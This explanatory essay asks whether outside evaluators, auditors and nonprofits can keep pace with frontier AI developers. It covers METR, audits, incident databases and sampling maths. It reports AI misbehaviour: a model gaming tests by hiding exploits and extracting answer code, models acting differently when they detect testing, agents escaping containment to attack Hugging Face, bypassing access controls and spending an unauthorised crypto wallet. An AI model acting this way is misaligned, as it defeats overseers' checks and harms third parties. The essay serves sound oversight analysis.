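# Is the AI industry too large and too fast for outside monitoring, and what can nonprofits do?

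## Who checks AI companies from outside, and what checking means

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. These models are general-purpose programs that learn from very large amounts of text and other data. They can write, program, analyse documents and, increasingly, act as "agents" that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human direction. Developers sell access to their models through chat services and through APIs, the interfaces on which other firms build their own software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best.

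AI developers hurry largely because one that stops releasing new models soon drops out of the leading group, and its customers can move to a rival. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting conflict of interest, in which the company that must judge whether a system is too risky to release is also competing on capability, speed and market position. Its safety teams come under pressure to test less or sign off early. Outside checks also take time and money, so a developer that accepts them while its rivals do not is at a disadvantage.

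Outside monitoring is any checking of an AI company's models or conduct by people the company does not employ or control. People use the terms for it loosely. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House document in September 2026 pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Auditors and evaluators do different jobs, and a company could keep that pledge without ever being audited.

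### One cheating model, five kinds of checking

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In June 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit that studies AI agents, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was about to release. METR gives a model software tasks of widely varying lengths and estimates its "time horizon", the task length, measured in hours of skilled human work, at which it succeeds half the time.

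METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests, meaning that it raised its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how the cheating attempts were counted. It was about 11.3 hours if they were marked as failures and 71 hours if they were left out, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If they were marked as successes, it was over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. METR regarded none of these figures as a robust measurement.

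The evaluation showed that the model cheats and how, but not why, and it gave little basis for predicting what the model would do elsewhere. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about other settings. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes such predictions even harder. Apollo Research, another evaluator with early access, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often in its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, did. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* noted that this could be good news, but that OpenAI had cautioned in its own documentation that it could also be a much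 worse sign. A model may still recognise tests but no longer write this down.

An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. One claim that bears on the cheating is that OpenAI does not train its models against their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR found this reassuring, since such training could push a model to hide its intentions. For the June evaluation, METR had a set-up guide, OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire, and API access to the model and its raw chain of thought. It could not inspect a training run with that material. An auditor would ask for the training records, interview the staff who ran the training, and compare both with what the company had promised.

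An audit's value depends on what the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", from the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, to the highest, where the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the upper two not yet feasible. Several of them work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, which gives them an interest in a larger role for outside assessors, but the low rating also applies to their own organisations' work. Even a good audit can miss problems that its standard doesn't cover, so a company whose model cheats on tests can pass if the standard contains nothing about cheating. Findings also go out of date, in some respects within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models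 and the software around them.

Incident investigation begins after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted several days and eventually involved hundreds of agents, according to Business Standard. METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident. Apollo Research argued afterwards that tests of the finished model could not have caught it, because it arose much earlier in development.

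Investigators try to find out what caused an incident. If a model cheated, they would ask whether particular runs of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) had strengthened the habit, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's remedy would fix the underlying cause. METR proposed questions like these in July 2026 and listed the access needed to answer them: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, and interviews with staff. The Decoder reported that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, though METR thought a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner. An investigation depends on someone noticing the incident and disclosing it, so a hundred cases of cheating that drew no attention and harmed nobody would probably never lead to one.

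Those quiet cases call for monitoring in the narrow sense, which means watching continuously or at regular intervals so that changes become visible. METR had run its tests on earlier models, so it could report that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested on the same set-up. OpenAI found a trend in the same direction in its tests of coding agents, where GPT-5.6 showed a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Other monitors track events in the world instead of testing models. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a database of AI incidents. Its entry *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) covers the agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke out of security tests. The entry is based on press coverage and has an AI-written summary. Such a database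 can show that incidents are becoming more frequent, but it provides little information about their causes and misses whatever stays inside a company.

Enforcement is the power to demand evidence, order a change, stop a release or impose a penalty. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, compared the Hugging Face investigation with an inquiry into a plane crash, where the public would be furious if the manufacturer limited the inquiry's scope. Fortune (2026) concluded that AI needs a regulator with the power to investigate and to force companies to hand over evidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, such a regulator could have demanded the training records that METR did not have. But it would still need people able to read the records and a rule to enforce, and cheating on a nonprofit's test breaks no law. The four other activities can go ahead with a company's consent or, in part, with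 public information alone, but enforcement needs a legal mandate, which no nonprofit has.

### The bodies that do the checking

Only a few dozen organisations worldwide check AI companies from outside, according to an estimate Andrew Freedman gave NPR. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that lobbies for government-licensed verifiers. The organisations differ in legal form and, more importantly, in where they get their evidence.

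| Kind of body | Examples | What they do | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical nonprofits | METR, Transluce, Redwood Research, SecureBio | Test models and safeguards; METR and Redwood Research have also investigated an incident | Access that companies grant, and models open to the public |
| Bodies that set standards or grade companies | AVERI, Future of Life Institute | AVERI works on standards for audits; the Future of Life Institute scores companies against one another | Public documents and published research |
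| Campaign groups | PauseAI, The Midas Project | Publicise companies' conduct and press for rules | Public documents and press reports |
| Firms | Faculty (part of Accenture), Apollo Research, Irregular, Vals AI | Test models, often for the developers; Vals AI publishes benchmark scores | Access under contract, and public models |
| State institutes | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test models before release and develop testing methods | Access by agreement with companies |

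Of the two bodies in the second row, only the Future of Life Institute assesses companies itself. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, campaigns for audits but does not carry them out. Its founder, Miles Brundage, is lead author of the auditing paper and spent seven years at OpenAI as a researcher and adviser. In an interview with Kahn (2026), *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, he called AVERI a think tank and expected accounting and testing firms, or new companies, to do the audits. The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index that compares companies indicator by indicator. For its indicator on company structure, Future of Life Institute (2026) used press reports to show, for example, that xAI had become a benefit corporation while Google DeepMind remained part of a for-profit company. Anyone can check those reports, but on whether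 a model cheats, or what happened in training, public sources are limited to what the company discloses.

Apollo Research is often listed as a nonprofit but no longer is one. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its nonprofit fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Investors led by the venture firm 50Y funded a new arm that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. Apollo reasoned that demand for its research and testing would outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. It reserved one board seat, and will reserve another as the board grows, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. This arrangement may well hold, but Apollo now evaluates frontier developers while seeking customers among companies at the frontier of building and using agents.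 METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, is not in that position.

Outside testers can also cause harm. Irregular, a security company that measures models' hacking ability before release, disclosed in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some of its test environments had unintentionally been connected to the internet, and that models had then taken offensive action against real systems. It has since fixed the fault and had the affected parties notified.

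State institutes have an official standing that the others lack. According to Brundage and colleagues, pre-release tests by the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed. The British institute (AISI) also belongs to an international network of such institutes, which has written guidance on good practice for third-party evaluators. The institutes' tests also depend on agreements with the developers. NPR reported in September 2026 that no law required developers to undergo third-party evaluation.

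*Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, presents third-party assessment as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement a company's expertise "where appropriate". These services are useful to developers but do not give assessors a say over what developers release.

### Why METR denied being an auditor

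METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were mistaken for audits. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started the group in 2022 inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation. The group tested both models under the name ARC Evals, and a report on them came out in March 2023. According to METR's *Updates*, it announced in September 2023 that it would become independent and took the name METR that December. By the end of May 2024, METR had published a correction, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. It wrote that nobody should consider GPT-4 or Claude "audited", and that the work had been an informal pilot or a research collaboration.

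It gave three reasons. METR had worked under a confidentiality agreement, with neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally committed to letting the findings influence the release decision. And METR had less access than a proper evaluation needs. OpenAI had provided several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, which could handle longer inputs and solved some problems better. The testers also couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further on a particular task), which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't reveal. GPT-4 had gone through an outside evaluation, but no outsider could have warned the public about it or delayed its release.

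METR has since moved from assessing models to assessing companies. METR (2025) announced regular assessments of each developer as a whole, to be combined into a public picture of the industry. The first pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR took care not to invite comparisons between the companies. The Future of Life Institute does set out to compare them, but with much less information. METR also reviews Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models and has stress-tested the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents. Much of this work verifies company claims using non-public information, so it comes close to an audit, but there is still no agreed standard.

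METR's right to publish has also grown since 2023, when it had none. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would receive access close to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the company could require narrow redactions but could not veto findings. The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and identify which findings depended on the redacted evidence.

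The terms of outside evaluations vary. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR understood this review as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions because of it. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that drew on non-public information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Evaluations still usually begin only with the developer's consent. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, of which 12 were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which METR tested without the companies' involvement.

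## The argument that AI has outgrown outside monitoring

In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). These efforts make sense only if outsiders with good rules and enough access could check the industry properly. Some critics doubt this because the industry is so large and is growing faster than the organisations that might check it.

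In full, their argument has four premises:

1. Workload: the work that needs checking grows with the industry.
2. Capacity: the amount of checking outsiders can do grows more slowly.
3. Proportion: checking must grow roughly as fast as the work it covers.
4. Threshold: below some level of coverage, the share of the work needing a check that actually gets one, checks give no useful assurance.

The conclusion is that outside monitoring fails, if not now then before long.

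People who make the argument usually defend the premises about workload and capacity and leave the other two unstated. One is that a bigger developer needs proportionally more checking. Unless that is true, developers can grow faster than evaluators without harm. The other is that checking becomes worthless below some level. Without that premise, it follows at most that outsiders will miss more each year.

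### What the critics have said

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that no government agency would be able to match the resources going into AI systems (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-108*). He had seen estimates of roughly $10 billion a month for start-ups working on artificial general intelligence, or human-like AI. He put that at about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research.

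Russell wanted regulators to be able to recall an AI system that breaks the rules and keep it off the market until its maker can show that it will never break them again. A recall could put a company out of business, so companies would have a strong incentive to spend their own money on understanding their systems. Regulators would still need enough staff to notice violations, but they wouldn't have to match the developers' budgets.

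Kevin Werbach, who directs the Wharton Accountable AI Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC (2026) that the evaluators' sector is "not robust enough right now". CNBC noted that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands of people. Both points concern current capacity and don't show how fast it can grow. In the same report, the head of Vals AI said the company had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 within the year.

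Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs came closest to making the whole argument. In October 2026, after Anthropic had agreed to give a METR team access close to an employee's, he told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He reasoned that people with an employee's access also have as much to read as an employee, from internal risk reviews to incident reports, and that six people who also have to design their own tests would spend most of their time keeping up. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

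Krell also supplied the two premises that others leave out. He said the real test was whether Anthropic would add embedded evaluators as its models became more capable, which is a version of the proportion premise. He based the threshold premise on security audits of large organisations, where he had seen two auditors find real problems in the areas they had time to reach. The rest, he said, was "sampling error dressed up as assurance". But he gave no figure for how many people would be enough, and he said he would rather have the six than not. That is hard to reconcile with a strict threshold, since a check that gives no useful assurance would not be worth having. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, welcomed the same arrangement without reservation and hoped it would become standard, but he did not discuss how many evaluators would be enough.

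Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it lacks. He also thinks auditors need access to people above all, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

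Matching a company role for role could mean that every developer needs a counterpart, or only that every kind of role does. Under the first reading, an audit team would have to grow with the company's headcount, which no nonprofit could afford. Under the second, the team needs a specialist in reinforcement learning whether the company employs twenty or two hundred of them. Chiodo's wording fits the second reading better. It sets a minimum size for an audit team, which rises when the company adds new specialisms but not when it hires more people for the old ones. Six people may well be too few by this standard, but an audit team need not be nearly as large as the company it audits.

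### Too fast, too secretive, too hard to measure, too powerful

Critics often combine the complaint that AI companies are too large with other complaints that need different remedies. More money and staff would help outside monitors that lack capacity, but would do much less about speed, secrecy, poor measurement or the companies' power.

Some testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they now get days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. They often share a single access point with a cap on usage, so a bigger team would hit the same cap. They need more time, which could come from longer access before release or from testing during training, as Apollo Research's head, Marius Hobbhahn, has urged. Slower development would also help, but no developer wants to slow down first. 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives career advice, therefore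 called for rules that bind all developers at once, and discussed safety checkpoints and limits on computing power. Cato Institute (2026) considers existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate frontier models, but points to FINRA, which oversees American securities firms under federal supervision, as an example of regulation that keeps pace with its industry.

Secrecy can make even simple facts hard to establish. When the leading developers declined to say how many people they employ on safety, a Mint columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to work it out from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The first three companies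 objected that the estimate was too low but gave no figures of their own. If about one employee in thirty works on safety, the companies' own safety teams fall far short of the one-to-one match with developers that the stricter reading of Chiodo's rule calls for.

The remedy for secrecy is to require disclosure. Russell told the U.S. Senate subcommittee that he had spent three years negotiating an agreement with a large online platform to study its data, but the company pulled out at the end. When he described this to an OECD official, the official said he was about the tenth person to tell the same story.

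Large and small teams alike struggle to measure AI systems. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that people haven't yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI well. Each step from a single model to a larger system, and then to many agents working together, adds new sources of variation in the results. Models can also recognise tests. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers found that OpenAI's Astra model could tell around half the time that it was being tested. A team twice as large would have the same doubts about the results of the same tests, so the remedy is research into better methods. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told senators in 2023 that without a way to measure the risks, regulation would be a rubber stamp.

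The complaint about power is that these companies have become too important to punish. West Hawaii Today's commentary *We may face another 'too big to fail' scenario* (2024) argued that OpenAI, the chip designer Nvidia and a handful of others had become so important to large businesses and national security that their collapse would be unacceptable. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* attributes this power to the industry's control over information and infrastructure. Experts and former government evaluators told Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be using their warnings about AI to set the terms for their own safety rules. If power is the problem, even complete monitoring would change little unless someone acted on the findings. Russell's recall power is one remedy. At the same hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal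 proposed giving private citizens the right to sue, because industries often capture the agencies that are supposed to regulate them.

A lack of access can look like a shortage of capacity. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all seem to arise because companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on their good side. If Chan is right, a legal right of access would relieve much of the apparent shortage. His explanation is less convincing for the cost of benchmarks, because a right of access to models would not lower the price of other things a benchmark may require. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a harder version of one hacking test would require his team to buy details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

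### When coverage falls, and when it doesn't

An example with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on the proportion premise. Suppose checking the industry properly would take 100 people this year and outside organisations have 40, so coverage is 40%. Each year, the industry's work doubles and the number of checkers grows by half.

If checking has to grow in proportion to the work, each year's coverage is 1.5 ÷ 2, or three quarters, of the year before, and it is below 10% after five years. But checking may instead take a fixed amount of work per company, if outsiders examine the same management, security practices and training procedures however many models the company builds. In that case, 100 people remain enough as long as the number of companies stays the same, and outsiders reach full coverage within three years. The table also has a mixed case, in which 80 of the original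 100 people do this fixed work and the number needed for the rest starts at 20 and doubles every year.

| Years from now | Checkers available | Coverage if checking grows with the work | Coverage in the mixed case | Coverage if checking is a fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 60 | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 90 | 23% | 56% | 90% |
| 3 | 135 | 17% | 56% | 100% |
| 4 | 203 | 13% | 51% | 100% |
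| 5 | 304 | 9% | 42% | 100% |

In the mixed case, coverage improves for two years, levels off and then declines, because the part of the checking that doubles eventually outweighs the part that stays fixed. A large fixed part therefore delays the decline by several years. To maintain coverage after that, evaluators would have to reduce the effort the growing part takes, most likely by automating it. In general, coverage does not fall as long as doubling the work to be checked increases the checking required by no more than half.

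Nobody has measured which column is closest to the truth for AI. In November 2025, METR set a goal of establishing "scaling laws" for automated monitors, meaning regular relationships that would predict how well they perform as conditions change. The proportion premise is a guess until someone has such results.

Some evidence supports this argument. The work inside a company can grow without any hiring. OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work, 80,000 Hours reported. Groups of agents may also behave in ways that are hard to predict from one agent. Russell told Politico that in the attack on Hugging Face, a thousand communicating agents had produced behaviour that no single agent could have, according to Antena 3's *Coșmarul AI-ului scăpat de sub control*. Experts interviewed for the same article want developers to test agents in large groups.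 If that is necessary, the number of models is a poor guide to the amount of testing, because one model can run in any number of combinations.

### How much coverage is enough

Even if coverage keeps falling, monitoring fails only when coverage is too low for checks to be useful. How much coverage is enough depends on what the checkers are trying to establish. They may need to see very little to show that a problem exists. For example, METR needed only a set of software tasks to find that GPT-5.6 Sol cheats.

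Showing that no problem exists is much harder. Brundage and colleagues point out that a small change, such as switching off a safety feature, can have large consequences, as can an act that is hard to detect, such as carrying a model's parameters out of a data centre on a USB stick. To rule these out, an auditor needs close to complete coverage and confidence that the company has left nothing out. Krell's doubts about six people are justified for that purpose, but much less so if the six are there to find and report problems.

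Partial checks can also do harm if readers take them as proof of safety. Scholl warns of this in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, but he blames incentives rather than a lack of coverage. He fears that developers who can choose among licensed verifiers will favour the quick and cheap ones, much as banks before the 2008 financial crisis could take risky bundles of loans to whichever credit rating agency would call them safe. Hiring more analysts would not have removed the pressure on the agencies to give favourable ratings. Likewise, an audit that covered everything at an AI company could still mislead if the auditor risked losing the client by reporting what it found.

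### The case that small teams can be enough

People who think outside monitoring can work start by pointing out that there are only a few frontier developers. The number of frontier models may also stay fairly stable. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models would exceed various amounts of training computation. About 30 publicly available models were above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations in April 2025, and Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. But when they counted only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The forecasts differ because training runs keep growing, which raises the second threshold but not the European Union's.

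A regulator that has to check every model above a fixed threshold therefore faces a rapidly growing list, while a nonprofit that follows only the leading models does not. The forecast is uncertain, with a 90% range of 6 to 35 models a year near the frontier, and it excludes models that companies never release. Monitoring a steady number of models could also become more work if each new model can do more and needs a wider range of tests.

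Brundage and colleagues would reduce the work further by auditing each company as a whole instead of each model separately. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing areas, such as governance and safety culture, in depth. A major release or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated tools would monitor what changes daily, such as how a model responds through its API. This is close to the mixed case in the table, with automation limiting the part of the work that grows.

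Monitoring capacity may also grow faster than the critics expect. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that more than 12,000 people work in AI assurance in Britain. That is far more than the specialist nonprofits employ, but the figure covers checks on AI systems of every kind, and techUK also reports a shortage of people with the right mix of skills. Inspection bodies have grown from small beginnings before. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), some twenty German entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865, and it became the first TÜV, part of what is now an international system of safety inspection.

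AI may let each checker do much more. The accounting firm KPMG used 100 AI agents to review a large company's financial statements alongside its human auditors, and its head of audit in Britain said the agents went deeper and at times asked better questions. But according to ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*, people had to instruct the agents, check their work throughout and approve the results, and KPMG did not think the technology was ready for thousands of audits.

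Financial auditing is also the strongest reply to the threshold premise. Investors have long relied on auditors who test only a sample of transactions, so auditors can be useful without checking everything. Christina Ho, a former member of the board that oversees American auditors, now works for an audit firm that uses AI to test every transaction. In The Daily Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill*, she presents this as a departure from normal practice.

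Unlike an invoice, a model may change when an auditor looks at it, which weakens the comparison with auditing. Transluce, the nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied what it told them about the person they were talking to. Krywko reported that the effects were small on average, but that the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length with people they took for AI lab employees. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. According to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, newer models no longer do so, and the field does not really know how to solve the problem. A sample of a model's behaviour is good evidence about the rest only if the model behaves the same way when it has no reason to think anyone is checking.

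## How much there is to check

The critics' first premise is that the amount of work to check grows with the industry. Whether they are right depends on what outsiders want to monitor: the frontier developers, the work that AI agents do inside those companies, or the businesses and people who use AI. These three differ greatly in size and growth rate.

### Developers, agents and users

Few companies develop frontier models, and one small organisation can follow the 15 or so new models a year that Kumar and Manning forecast near the frontier. Much of the checking also takes a fixed amount of work per company, however many models it releases. The claim that the industry is too large to monitor is therefore weakest for these developers.

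Work inside the AI companies is growing very fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as one workday. Until June, the agents had run for less time in total than people worked. By autumn, the figure had risen from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays a day for each researcher, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's November update put the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. The working time that staff documented on safety and alignment grew more slowly, rising 77% from January to September.

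Running time is a crude guide to how much needs checking. An agent that spends all night on a test that keeps failing adds hours to the total but produces little that anyone needs to read. People also see much of the work already. OpenAI found that researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. It counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

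But the ratio covers only some of the coding agents that researchers use. It leaves out the models that OpenAI is still training or testing, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test. Such models may need more checking per hour than the public versions. Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, told reporters that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and run without internal safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*).

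Public use is larger still. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that OpenAI alone has more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers. Six months after opening an account, people send about 50% more messages a day than in their first month. Overall, 88% of organisations and 53% of people use AI, according to Stanford University figures reported by ComplexDiscovery. No outside body could review more than a small fraction of this use, and most of it is private and harmless.

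### Counting the failures

Outsiders could skip the harmless part if they had a good count of what goes wrong. The best-known count comes from the AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Its editors recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. The OECD's monitor, which uses software to collect cases from news in many languages, recorded 435 in January 2026. Its six-month average was 326 a month. At that rate, it would record almost 4,000 a year, about eleven times the database's 2025 total.

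The two counts differ because the projects collect cases differently. People check each submission to the AI Incident Database against a set threshold, which produces better records but takes longer. The database's sources also lean towards English-language media and prominent cases. Both counts are rising sharply, and the AI Incident Database's rose by 55% in 2025. To tell whether AI became more or less dangerous per use, we would also need to know how much AI use grew that year.

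Most incidents probably never reach either project. In a survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2025, the same share as the year before, but half of those affected had three to five incidents, up from 30%. These organisations are not a random sample of OpenAI's customers, but if even 0.8% of its 2.5 million business customers had an incident in 2025, that would be 20,000 businesses, more than fifty times the number in the AI Incident Database.

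Companies can count incidents involving their own models, but they choose which to publish. In September 2026, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of misalignment, meaning cases where a model did something its developers had not authorised and would not have wanted. By mid-October, it had disclosed 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

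Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later, so any count of incidents from recent months will be too low. OpenAI also warned that the first reports were neither a full account nor evidence of how often models misbehave, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. It has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders made them public. The 19 cases show that several kinds of misbehavior occur, but they can't be used to estimate whether OpenAI's models misbehave once in a hundred tasks or once in ten million.

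### Models that have left the building

Watching a few companies would nearly be enough if every capable model stayed on their computers. The developer of a closed model can see what people ask it, block users and withdraw the model. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, offer none of these controls. The best of them are now only months behind the best closed models, so they count as frontier models under Brundage and colleagues' definition, which allows a lag of up to a year. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, to which more than 100 experts contributed, warned that users can remove such models' safeguards and run them outside any monitored environment, as Wray (2026) noted in the opinion article *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*.

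Outside monitors have no central log of how downloaded models are used from which to pick cases. Users can train a downloaded model further, so a test of the original is poor evidence about the altered copies. And if testers find something dangerous, the developer can't recall the model, which weakens the remedy that Stuart Russell proposed to the Senate.

Open weights help outsiders too, since they can test open-weight models without asking anyone, as METR did with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Watching the leading closed developers also gives some warning of what open models will be able to do. If an evaluator finds that a closed model can carry out a dangerous attack, people will probably be able to download one with the same ability some months later, and banks, hospitals and software companies can use those months to prepare. That is a good reason to keep watching the leading developers,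 but it doesn't cover what people do with the models they download.

### How far a random sample goes

Where logs exist, evaluators can check a random sample instead of reading them all. If a model fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases include no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*, so an evaluator who checks that many cases has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With a 1% failure rate, that takes about 300 cases.

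The formula doesn't include the total number of cases, which barely affects the sample size. An evaluator needs 299 samples from a billion cases and 294 from ten thousand. Rarer failures take more work to find, as the table shows. The reading times assume that a person needs five minutes per case.

| Failure rate | Random samples for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Reading time for one person | Failures in a billion cases |
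|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 25 hours | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 250 hours | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 2,500 hours | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 250,000 hours | 1,000 |

The work in the top row would take one person three or four days, and the work in the bottom row would take about 140 people a year.

Testing a sample also can't rule out rare failures. An evaluator who finds no failures in 300 random cases can be 95% confident that the model fails in less than about 1% of all such cases. A chatbot that handles a billion conversations could still fail in millions of them.

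The proportion premise is the claim that checking must grow as fast as the work. It is false if evaluators want to know how often a model fails, because 300 samples measure the failure rate equally well before and after use grows a thousandfold. But evaluators may instead want to find at least one of a fixed number of failures. If there are ten failures, they must read about 26% of all cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and if there is only one, they must read 95%. In both cases, the reading doubles when the number of cases doubles. The theft of a model's parameters is a failure of this kind, since one theft is enough to do the damage.

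### What the calculation takes for granted

The 3 ÷ *p* rule works only if the evaluators, or someone they trust, draw the cases at random from a complete list. If the company picks the transcripts, 300 clean ones are little evidence about the rest, because the company could have left out the bad ones. OpenAI's 19 published cases have the opposite bias, because OpenAI chose them for having gone wrong.

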